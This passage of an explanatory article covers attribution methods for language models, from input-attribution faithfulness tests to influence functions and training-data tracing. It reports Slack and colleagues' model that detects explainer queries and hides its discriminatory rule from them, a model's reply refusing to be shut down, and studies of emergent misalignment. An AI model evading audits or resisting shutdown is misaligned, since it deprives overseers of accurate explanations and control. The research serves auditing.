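| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 4= | 0.574 | 5 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 4= | 0.568 | 7 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 6 | 0.570 | 6 |
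| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 7 | 0.603 | 1 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 8 | 0.592 | 2 |

Under the original measure, random numbers scored higher than six real attribution methods because the random numbers kept the most words. The two methods that kept the fewest words moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Across five datasets, it had the best average corrected comprehensiveness for both models, while no method clearly led on sufficiency. Its lead on Llama comes entirely from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, without which it would rank fourth. Every method scored above 1.5 on that dataset, meaning that removing some of the words shifted the output further than blanking all of them. This looks more like an effect of broken input than of missing evidence. For each dataset and model, Huang and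 Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses by what performed best on these same measures. When they froze the model's attention weights at their original values, so that it couldn't redirect attention after words were removed, Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine methods on Llama's average comprehensiveness.

The correction removes one source of unfairness but doesn't make the tests reliable. On short film-review sentences, random scores had the best corrected comprehensiveness of all nine methods for Mistral. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan don't determine whether the models needed the surrounding words or the attributions ranked the top words wrongly. They also acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text.

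### Retraining or scrambling the model

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues dealt with the unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on them, in a test called *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"). An experimenter computes attributions for every training and test example, replaces the highest-scoring parts with an uninformative value, trains a new model from scratch on the altered data and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. Because the new model has learned from inputs with gaps, a larger fall in accuracy shows that the removed parts held information about the answer. On image classifiers, they found that several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random removal.

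However, retraining produces a different model from the one whose output needed explaining. In the review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", the original model may have relied only on "superb". When that word is removed, the new model can learn to use "wonderful" instead, so accuracy stays high and a correct attribution fails the test. An attribution can also look worse than it is if the gaps reveal the label. If a method mostly removes words from the end of positive reviews and the start of negative ones, the new model can predict the label from the position of the gap. Retraining a large language model for every method and every level of removal also usually takes too much compute.

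In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues published a test that changes the network rather than the input. They replaced the weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and computed the attributions again. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so the attributions should change. Some hardly did, including those from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method whose pictures mostly traced the edges of objects. A method that fails in this way can't be explaining what the model learned. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the attributions depend on the weights, which would also be true of a formula that turned the weights into meaningless numbers.

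### What some scores cannot guarantee

Even an attribution computed without error may not support the conclusion a user draws from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) gives the example of a study of clinical trials in which researchers treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The paper proves that this kind of inference is unsafe for a large family of methods.

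The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness, as before, makes the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own function. There are also two assumptions about the setting:

- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
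- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple bent line outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

A loan model with one input, income, shows why the attribution scores fail. Suppose the model outputs 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.7 at the applicant's income. Completeness then fixes the attribution at +0.5, however the model behaves in between. In one such model, the output may still be rising at the applicant's income, so earning slightly more would help the applicant. In another, it may have peaked and begun to fall, so earning slightly more would hurt. The attribution is the same for both. The proof uses linearity to extend this construction to models with many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution score and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both.

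Suppose a user has to decide between two such behaviours from the attribution alone. *Specificity* is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and *sensitivity* is the probability of recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

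This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the awkward models that the proof relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data, such as credit applications, and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. They found the true answers by varying the input directly. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

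They tested no language models, and each input in the image experiments was a single pixel, a much smaller unit than a word. The theorem also assumes continuous inputs. They write that the proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. Still, a similar error occurred with "not good", where integrated gradients gave "good" a positive score although deleting it raised the output.

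The theorem doesn't rule out reliable answers to narrower questions. All these methods work for linear models, and a gradient correctly describes a sufficiently small change. A user can also test a specific change directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The paper's formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting such an effect with five runs of the model, and no false alarms. Testing ten inputs that vary together takes roughly 20,000 runs. Direct testing is therefore practical for checking whether one sentence affected an answer, but much less practical for an open-ended search through combinations.

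### Disagreement and deliberate manipulation

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared popular attribution methods on the same predictions and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how to rank them, and whether each raised or lowered the model's output. They called this the *disagreement problem*. Practitioners they interviewed had no principled way to resolve such conflicts and often relied on a method they knew.

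Two attribution methods can disagree even when both calculations are correct, as occlusion and integrated gradients did about "good" in the sentiment example. Someone who has first decided what they want to predict can check which score predicts it. Agreement between closely related methods, such as integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, isn't strong evidence that they are faithful, since they can share the same error.

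A model's owner who is free to choose the method can also choose the most flattering explanation. The owner can even design the model so that the method gives a misleading explanation, as Slack and colleagues did in 2020 with the biased model that made SHAP credit a harmless attribute. LIME and many versions of SHAP query a model on artificial variations of the input, so the researchers trained a detector to tell these variations from real data. Their model made discriminatory decisions when the input looked real and used a harmless rule when it looked artificial, so LIME and SHAP mostly described the harmless rule.

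This attack works because altered inputs don't look like real ones, which also undermines deletion tests. An outside auditor therefore shouldn't rely on queries that a company can easily recognise. Queries made by changing real applications in realistic ways would be harder to detect.

### Training the model to accept missing words

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, respond to these problems by changing how the model is trained. They work at the company Guide Labs, and their last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2018 work on randomised weights. They define an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict the effect of a change to the input or the model's internal values:

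$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the actual change in the logit of output $y$, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change predicted from the scores, and $\xi$ is the error allowed. *Validity* requires the change to the input to be of a kind that training prepared the model for. Deleting words from the prompt of an ordinary language model generally fails this condition.

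Their model, Steerling-8B, is a *diffusion language model* with eight billion parameters. During training, a special mask token replaces some of the words and the model learns to restore them. Because the model was trained on many texts with gaps, masking a word is a reasonable way to test the effect of removing it.

This largely answers the objection about unfamiliar text, but it doesn't make the input scores faithful. Madsen and colleagues define a word's contribution as the change in the logit when a mask replaces it, but they calculate the scores with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The model was trained on masks and real words, but the path from mask to word passes through mixtures of the two, which the paper wrongly describes as states the model was trained on. Integrated gradients also remains complete and linear with a better baseline, so the impossibility theorem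 still applies unless training restricts the model further. Checking whether the scores match the definition would require masking individual words and comparing the changes in the logit with the scores. The four interpretability metrics the paper tracks all concern internal concepts and don't include this comparison.

The model's design does give an exact breakdown of its last step. Before computing the logits, the model represents its internal state as a sum of more than 33,000 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed ones and a remainder, so each concept's contribution to a logit can be calculated directly. In Steerling-8B, after pretraining and a shorter second stage of training, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88 per cent of the total size of these contributions. The breakdown doesn't explain how earlier layers determine which concepts to activate, and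 Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

They used two comparisons to measure how much interpretability reduces capability. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. Those models differ from it in other ways too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability. For a closer comparison, they trained smaller models with and without the concept component, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and report a small offset that doesn't grow with computing power. In the smallest models, the concept component makes up 89 per cent of the roughly 10 million parameters, which distorts the trend. Its share falls to 4 per cent in Steerling-8B, whose loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 the trend predicted.

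The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak during pretraining. The researchers blame a schedule that came to mask too much of the text. A short trial with a different mix of data raised accuracy from 30 to 42 per cent. The model also responded poorly to steering, and roughly a third of concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. They say these edits failed the validity condition because pretraining had never included such changes, so they added a steering phase to later training. All of these results come from the company's own tests of its model.

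## Tracing an output to the training data

The ideal experiment for training data attribution is *leave-one-out retraining*, which means training the whole model again without one example. Scoring a million examples this way would take a million extra training runs.

An influence function estimates how removing a training example would change a model's output, without retraining the model. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) traces the idea to robust statistics, which studies how much single data points can distort an estimate. Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

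### From retraining to a formula

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on a training example $z$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$ instead. Setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradient is zero:

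$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta) = 0$$

The matrix $H$ is the *Hessian*, which contains the second derivatives of $L$. It describes curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. Solving for the derivative and multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the predicted shift in the parameters. Multiplying that by the gradient of an output $f$ gives the predicted change in the output:

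$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters after training without $z$. For a language model, $f$ is usually the loss on the *query*, the answer under investigation. A positive value then means the answer would have been less likely without $z$.

The training gradient, $\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$, gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, converts that pull into movement. The parameters barely move in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data holds them in place, but they move a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The query gradient, $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$, measures how much the movement changes the answer. An example therefore gets a large score only if it moves parameters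 that the answer depends on.

A model with one parameter is enough to test the formula. Suppose it estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$. The loss is lowest at 3, where the three gradients, 2, 1 and −3, sum to zero. The curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will shift the estimate by $\frac{1}{3}\times 1\times(-3) = -1$. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the estimate actually shifts by −1.5.

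The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, although only two of the three examples remain after the removal. With 100 copies of each number, the error is tiny. Removing one 6 then moves the estimate by −0.01003, against a predicted −0.01. The approximation is good when each example plays only a small part in determining the estimate.

Removing all 100 copies of the 6 brings the problem back, because their scores add up to −1 but the estimate again moves by −1.5. Web text is full of repetition, so a widely repeated claim can have a large effect on a model even though no single page gets a high score. Adding up the pages' scores can also misjudge their combined effect.

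The formula also treats the query's loss as a straight line, which adds another error. Suppose the query is the number 4, for which the original three-number model has a loss of 0.5 and a slope of −1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 raises this loss by 1, but the loss actually rises by 2.625, partly because of this added error.

### Assumptions that language models break

The derivation sets the gradient to zero, which assumes that training reached a minimum. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neither assumption holds for a large language model, because developers often stop training while the loss is still falling, and many changes to the parameters don't change the loss. The curvature is zero in these flat directions, so $H$ has no inverse. The formula can also give the wrong sign where the curvature is negative.

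The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. It works like a penalty for moving away from the current parameters. The inverse then exists if $\lambda$ is large enough, but damping also changes the prediction. In the three-number example, a $\lambda$ of 1 would halve the predicted shift to −0.5. According to Deng and colleagues, the accuracy of influence functions is sensitive to $\lambda$, which is hard to tune without knowing the right answers.

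Bae and colleagues concluded in 2022 that influence functions, as researchers compute them for neural networks, estimate the effect of removing a training example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were, rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. That estimate may still be useful, but most users think they are getting the leave-one-out effect.

Gradient-based scores can also miss memorised text. If the model already predicts a training example almost perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero, and so is its score, even though the model may have taken its answer from that text.

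Even retraining doesn't give a unique answer. Training the same model twice on the same data generally gives different parameters, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) separate the error that a better attribution method could remove from the variation that no method could attribute to the data. This random variation could easily be larger than the effect of one document among billions. Researchers can average over several trained models to describe what such training tends to produce, or fix all the random choices and study one particular model.

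### Making the calculation affordable

A model with eight billion parameters has a Hessian with $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Scoring a whole dataset also requires computing a gradient for every training example, each with eight billion numbers.

The crudest shortcut is to leave out the Hessian and use the dot product of the two gradients, $\nabla f\cdot\nabla\ell$, as the score. It is large when the example and the query would move the parameters in the same direction. This treats all directions as equally easy to move in, so the score no longer accounts for how the other training data affects how far the model would shift.

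*TracIn*, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, adds up these products over the course of training:

$$\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

The sum is over the steps $t$ that used the example, where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size. In practice, researchers use a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, instead of every step. TracIn doesn't require the loss to be at a minimum or to have positive curvature. However, it estimates how much the query's loss changed while the model was training on the example, which may differ from the example's effect on the final model.

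Suppose the mean-estimating model starts at 0 and takes one step each on 6, 1 and 2, with a step size of 0.5. Its estimate moves to 3, then 2, and stays at 2. The step on the 6 cuts the loss on the query 4 from 8 to 0.5, a drop of 7.5. TracIn's formula gives 12 because it assumes the loss changes in a straight line. Without the 6, the model would have finished at 1.25, with a loss of 3.78 instead of 2, so the 6 lowered the final loss by only 1.78. TracIn's formula also assumes plain gradient steps, while most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the steps.

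*EK-FAC* keeps the curvature but simplifies it. It ignores interactions between layers and replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's input activations and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC treats these two factors as statistically independent, which reduces the layer's matrix to two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, while the two smaller ones have 34 million in total. Finally, EK-FAC adjusts the curvature along the main directions of the smaller matrices.

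Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to study language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They left out the attention layers and used word overlap with the query to preselect training passages. As they noted, word matching can miss more abstract connections, and a passage the filter excludes gets no score, however much it influenced the answer. The simplifications also leave errors that more data can't remove.

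Other methods compress the gradients. Park and colleagues introduced one in *TRAK* (2023). They replace the model with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, so that the curvature can be computed from gradients alone, and multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to a few thousand numbers. Up to a constant factor, the score of example $i$ is

$$\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

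where $\phi_q$ and $\phi_i$ are the compressed gradients of the query and the example, $\Phi$ stacks those of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer for example $i$. The formula is the influence function in miniature. TRAK averages the scores over several models to reduce the effect of random training differences, so it needs several models. For one language model, Deng and colleagues list gradients of 300 million numbers compressed to 4,000, with ten models in the average. Random compression approximately preserves the products between gradients, but the compressed curvature ignores every direction that the compression discards.

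*LoGra* compresses a layer's input activations and output gradients separately before combining them, which avoids building the full gradient. Users can store the compressed gradients of the training data and reuse them for each new query, though storing them takes a lot of disk space. *TrackStar*, which its developers scaled to the pretraining of an eight-billion-parameter model, also corrects for curvature and then rescales every compressed gradient to the same length. Its scores therefore measure how closely two gradients point in the same direction and no longer predict how much the output would change.

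### Following the training run

*Unrolling* methods trace an example's effect through the rest of training, so they don't need a minimum either. In the run on 6, 1 and 2, the step on the 6 moves the estimate by 3. Each later step halves the gap between the runs with and without it, first to 1.5 and then to 0.75, which is the true difference between 2 and 1.25. In general, every later step multiplies the gap by roughly $I - \eta_t H_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ the Hessian at that step:

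$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \approx \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\Big[\prod_{t>s}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$$

Here $s$ is the step that used $z$, and the later steps multiply in order. If the 6 had come last, the gap would have been 2.375. The order of the data therefore matters, and an ordinary influence function can't show this. Unrolling every step of a long run takes a lot of storage and computation. *SOURCE*, from Bae and colleagues (2024), averages over possible runs and divides training into a few segments, treating the curvature as roughly constant within each.

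Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this approximation with their method, MAGIC. It fixes the starting parameters and the data order, then applies the chain rule backwards through every training step to compute the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight. It works with Adam as well as simpler optimisers. The training run must be *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect on the output. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, but developers can often find a similar one that is.

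An auditor who has only the finished model can't use MAGIC, and each new query requires another pass back through training. MAGIC's derivatives are exact, but they still only approximate the effect of removing data. For the data 1, 2 and 6, the exact derivative gives −1, as before, but the true change is −1.5. Ilyas and Engstrom found MAGIC's predictions nearly perfect when they removed a random 1 per cent of the training data.

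### Influence without the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the observation that small random changes to a model's parameters raise some losses and lower others. If the loss on a training example and the loss on a query tend to rise and fall together, the two depend on the same parameters in similar ways. The *Bayesian influence function* is the negative of this covariance:

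$$\text{BIF}(z,f) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell(z;\theta),\, f(\theta)\big)$$

The covariance is calculated over parameters near the trained ones, with low-loss parameters the most likely. In the three-number example, these parameters are spread around 3 with a variance of one third. The covariance between the losses on the 6 and on the query 4 is then 1.06. This is close to the result from the ordinary influence function, which predicts that removing the 6 raises the query's loss by 1. The extra 0.06 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the ordinary formula ignores.

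The researchers collect samples of the model's parameters by repeatedly taking a small gradient step, adding random noise and pulling the result back towards the trained parameters. At each sample, they compute the loss on every training example and query they want to compare. The same samples also give scores for individual tokens. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". It suits a small number of queries or token-level questions, while EK-FAC is more efficient for many queries because they can share its initial computation.

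Sampling a neural network's parameters properly is very difficult, so the covariance can be biased. The amount of noise and the strength of the pull also partly determine what the method measures, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose them.

The method in *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) resembles ContextCite but uses random subsets of the training data instead of random masks over the prompt. The researchers keep the model fixed and, for each subset, train a small add-on that uses activations from one layer to adjust the output logits. Each add-on must improve predictions on its own subset and leave predictions on other data mostly unchanged. To explain a query, they switch on each add-on in turn and record how much the query's loss falls. They then use Lasso to find a few training examples whose membership in the subsets accounts for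 these changes.

The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets to cover about 11.4 million examples. In sparse recovery theory, the number of subsets needed to find 50 influential examples among that many is proportional to $50\ln(11{,}400{,}000/50)$, which is about 617. The theory doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so this is only a rough guide. The method also depends on influence being concentrated in a few examples and on their effects being additive. One training objective pushes the add-ons towards additive responses, so a good additive fit afterwards is weak evidence that real influences are additive.

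The paper's introduction describes the add-ons as fitted to the results of retraining, but its method section says they need no retrained models. The add-ons imitate what extra training on a subset might do, which is less direct evidence than retraining. On a model with 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, compared with 52 for LoGra and 116 for AirRep, which scores examples with a trained text encoder. Dagli and colleagues extrapolated the LoGra and AirRep times from partial runs. STRIDE's predictions matched actual retraining better than those of the other two methods, but still only weakly.

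One example shows why such results need checking. A model continued a prompt about humans trying to shut it down with "not be shut down. I will not be silenced." STRIDE traced this output to a text advising federal contractors on a US government shutdown. The text may have influenced the output, or STRIDE may have only picked up a shared word. Retraining the model without the text would help to settle this.

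The influence formula gives the same result if the query and the training example swap places, because the Hessian is symmetric. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* by training on the answer rather than the training example. They make one copy of the model more likely to produce the answer and another less likely, with ten small steps each, and rank training examples by the absolute difference in their loss between the copies. This ranking needs no gradients of individual examples, but every new answer requires running both copies over the training data. Because the difference is absolute, the ranking doesn't distinguish examples that supported the answer from those that worked against it. The experiments used small models trained on at most 230 million tokens.

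### Reaching back through fine-tuning

All of these methods are harder to apply when a model has gone through several stages of training. If a fine-tuned assistant gives a wrong date, the date may come from a pretraining document that isn't in the fine-tuning data. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extends influence functions to trace a fine-tuned model's prediction back to its pretraining data. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) combines this approach with EK-FAC to handle larger models.

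The 2025 paper assumes that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values, and represents this with a penalty on the distance between them. Removing a pretraining example shifts the pretrained parameters, and because of the penalty, part of that shift carries over to the fine-tuned parameters.

Suppose pretraining on 1, 2 and 6 gives an estimate of 3, their mean, and fine-tuning on 5 minimises $\frac{1}{2}(5-\theta)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(\theta-3)^2$, where the second term is a penalty for moving away from 3. The result is 4. Without the 6, pretraining would have given 1.5 and fine-tuning 3.25, so removing the 6 shifts the final estimate by −0.75, half of the −1.5 shift after pretraining. With a weaker penalty, the fraction would be smaller. The researchers add the penalty after the fact, and real fine-tuning may not have used one, so the estimated influence of pretraining depends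 partly on the penalty strength they choose. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the model learns from rewards for its own answers. Dagli and colleagues leave extending STRIDE to reinforcement learning for future work.

### Attributing a trait instead of one answer

Someone auditing a model often cares less about one answer than about a tendency, such as flattery or malice. If the query is a single flattering reply about a poem, the highest-scoring training examples may be about poems. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction $v$ in activation space that represents the trait. The output in the formula becomes the strength of the trait in the activations $a(x)$ at a chosen layer:

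$$f(\theta) = v\cdot a(x;\theta)$$

The rest of the calculation, including EK-FAC, stays the same. A direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or a *probe*, a simple model trained to detect the trait in activations. The method still needs inputs $x$, so the researchers use the answers in which the fine-tuned model showed the trait most strongly.

Dropping the Hessian and simplifying further gives two faster methods, which compare activations and need no gradients. Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 training examples, excluding the initial Hessian computation.

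| Method | What it measures for a training example | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Predicted effect on the loss of chosen answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Predicted effect on the strength of the trait | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | How much more the training answer expresses the trait than the model's own answer to the same prompt | 142 |
| Vector Filter | How strongly the training answer expresses the trait | 57 |

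The twentyfold speed-up in the paper therefore belongs to Vector Filter. Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function.

To test the rankings, the researchers used *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. When the answers were rated for sycophancy instead, Projection Difference did best on two.

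The fast methods worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with extreme political opinions. They did much worse on school maths problems with wrong solutions, where Vector Filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. A wrong solution doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave that way. Vector Filter measures what a text expresses before the model trains on it, so it can give a high score to an answer the model would have written anyway, even though training on that answer would change the model little.

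On a real set of assistant conversations, however, the simplest method, Vector Filter, performed best. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a Qwen model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same 67 with an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small, and they depend on a language model's judgement.

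Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activate. For a violent answer about revenge that mentioned identity checks and free-speech law, ordinary influence functions identified features for legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence identified features for slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The researchers report that the top feature from Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature from influence functions, but this ratio means little because the scores measure changes in different quantities.

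### Matching text in the corpus

A much simpler way to connect an answer to the training data is to search the data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2025) does this across trillions of training tokens. It relies on a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, the tool can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the corpus, then uses BM25, a standard formula for scoring word overlap, to rank the documents that contain them.

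Exact matching is fast and its results are easy to check, but small edits break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In longer snippets, each renamed variable split the match into short fragments that also occurred in many other documents. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked.

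The matches may also fall outside the part of an answer that most needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in the decision itself. A decision is shorter than the reasoning before it, which probably explains some of the gap. But matched phrases in the reasoning don't show why the model decided as it did.

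A match shows that the training data contained the text, which an influence estimate can't do for text outside its list of candidates. But the text may not have affected the answer. Thousands of pages may contain "the capital of Texas is Austin", and removing any one of them probably wouldn't change the answer. A French page stating the same fact could have affected the answer without matching any of its phrases.

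Dagli and colleagues observed this difference when they planted copies of maths test problems in a model's fine-tuning data. AirRep's text encoder found the planted copy for 89.8 per cent of the problems the model had memorised and for 94.2 per cent of those it hadn't. Finding a copy therefore gave no indication of whether the model had learned from it.

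## How well training data attribution holds up when checked

A high attribution score doesn't prove that a training example affected the answer, and neither does a matching phrase. To check the scores against evidence they trust more, some researchers retrain the model and measure what changes. Others plant the right answer in the training data and see whether the scores identify it. An attribution method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

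### Four yardsticks

Influence functions try to predict the result of leave-one-out retraining, so retraining is the most direct test of them. But it is slow, and random differences between runs or repetition in the data can hide an example's effect, so researchers sometimes use less direct tests. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues validated their EK-FAC estimates against more compute-intensive ways of calculating influence. That tests the calculation, but not whether the formula predicts the result of retraining.

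The *linear datamodeling score* uses larger removals. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each subset $S_j$ and record the output. The attribution method predicts that output by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset:

$$g(S_j) = \sum_{i\in S_j} \tau_i$$

The result is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Suppose examples A, B and C have attributions of 3, 1 and −1. Summing these gives predictions of 4, 2 and 0 for the subsets AB, AC and BC. If the actual log-probabilities of the answer are −0.5, −0.9 and −0.8, the method has ranked the best subset correctly but swapped the other two, and the correlation is 0.5. Because each subset leaves out a large part of the data, the correlation mostly measures whether the attributions add up correctly over the whole dataset. It is a weak check on the top ten examples, which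 are the ones an auditor would read.

Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, proposed the *tail-patch score* as a test for large models. They train the finished model for one more step on a highly ranked example and measure how much the probability of the answer rises. This avoids retraining from scratch, but it measures the example's effect on the finished model, which may be zero if the model has already learned what the example contains.

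Finally, researchers can test *retrieval* by counting how many documents known to support the answer a method ranks near the top. The usual baseline is BM25, which scores a document by the query words it contains:

$$\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{c_w\,(k+1)}{c_w + k\,(1-b+b\,L/\bar L)}$$

Here $c_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the document, IDF gives rare words more weight, and $L/\bar L$ is the document's length relative to the average. The constants $k$ and $b$ limit the credit for repeated words and long documents. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would rank passages the same way for a model that had never learned the fact. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more influence on the model's predictions.

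### Removing a pattern and training again

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined retrieval with retraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every training sentence they could find that had it. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, then kept only the test questions that the first got right and the second got wrong. A good attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly for those questions.

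Each grammar question pairs a correct sentence, such as "There are few cars", with an incorrect one, such as "There are all cars". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, so that anything the two share, such as the topic of cars, cancels out. The models used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

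The results varied greatly between patterns. For "there are" sentences with words like "few", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the pattern. The highest share was 51 per cent for word order in questions, 51 per cent for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, a sentence counted only if it named both entities, such as Paris and France. The highest share was 35 per cent for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia.

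In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top sentences from K-FAC (EK-FAC without its final adjustment) named only one of the two entities, and 19 per cent named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a lone name in a very short text.

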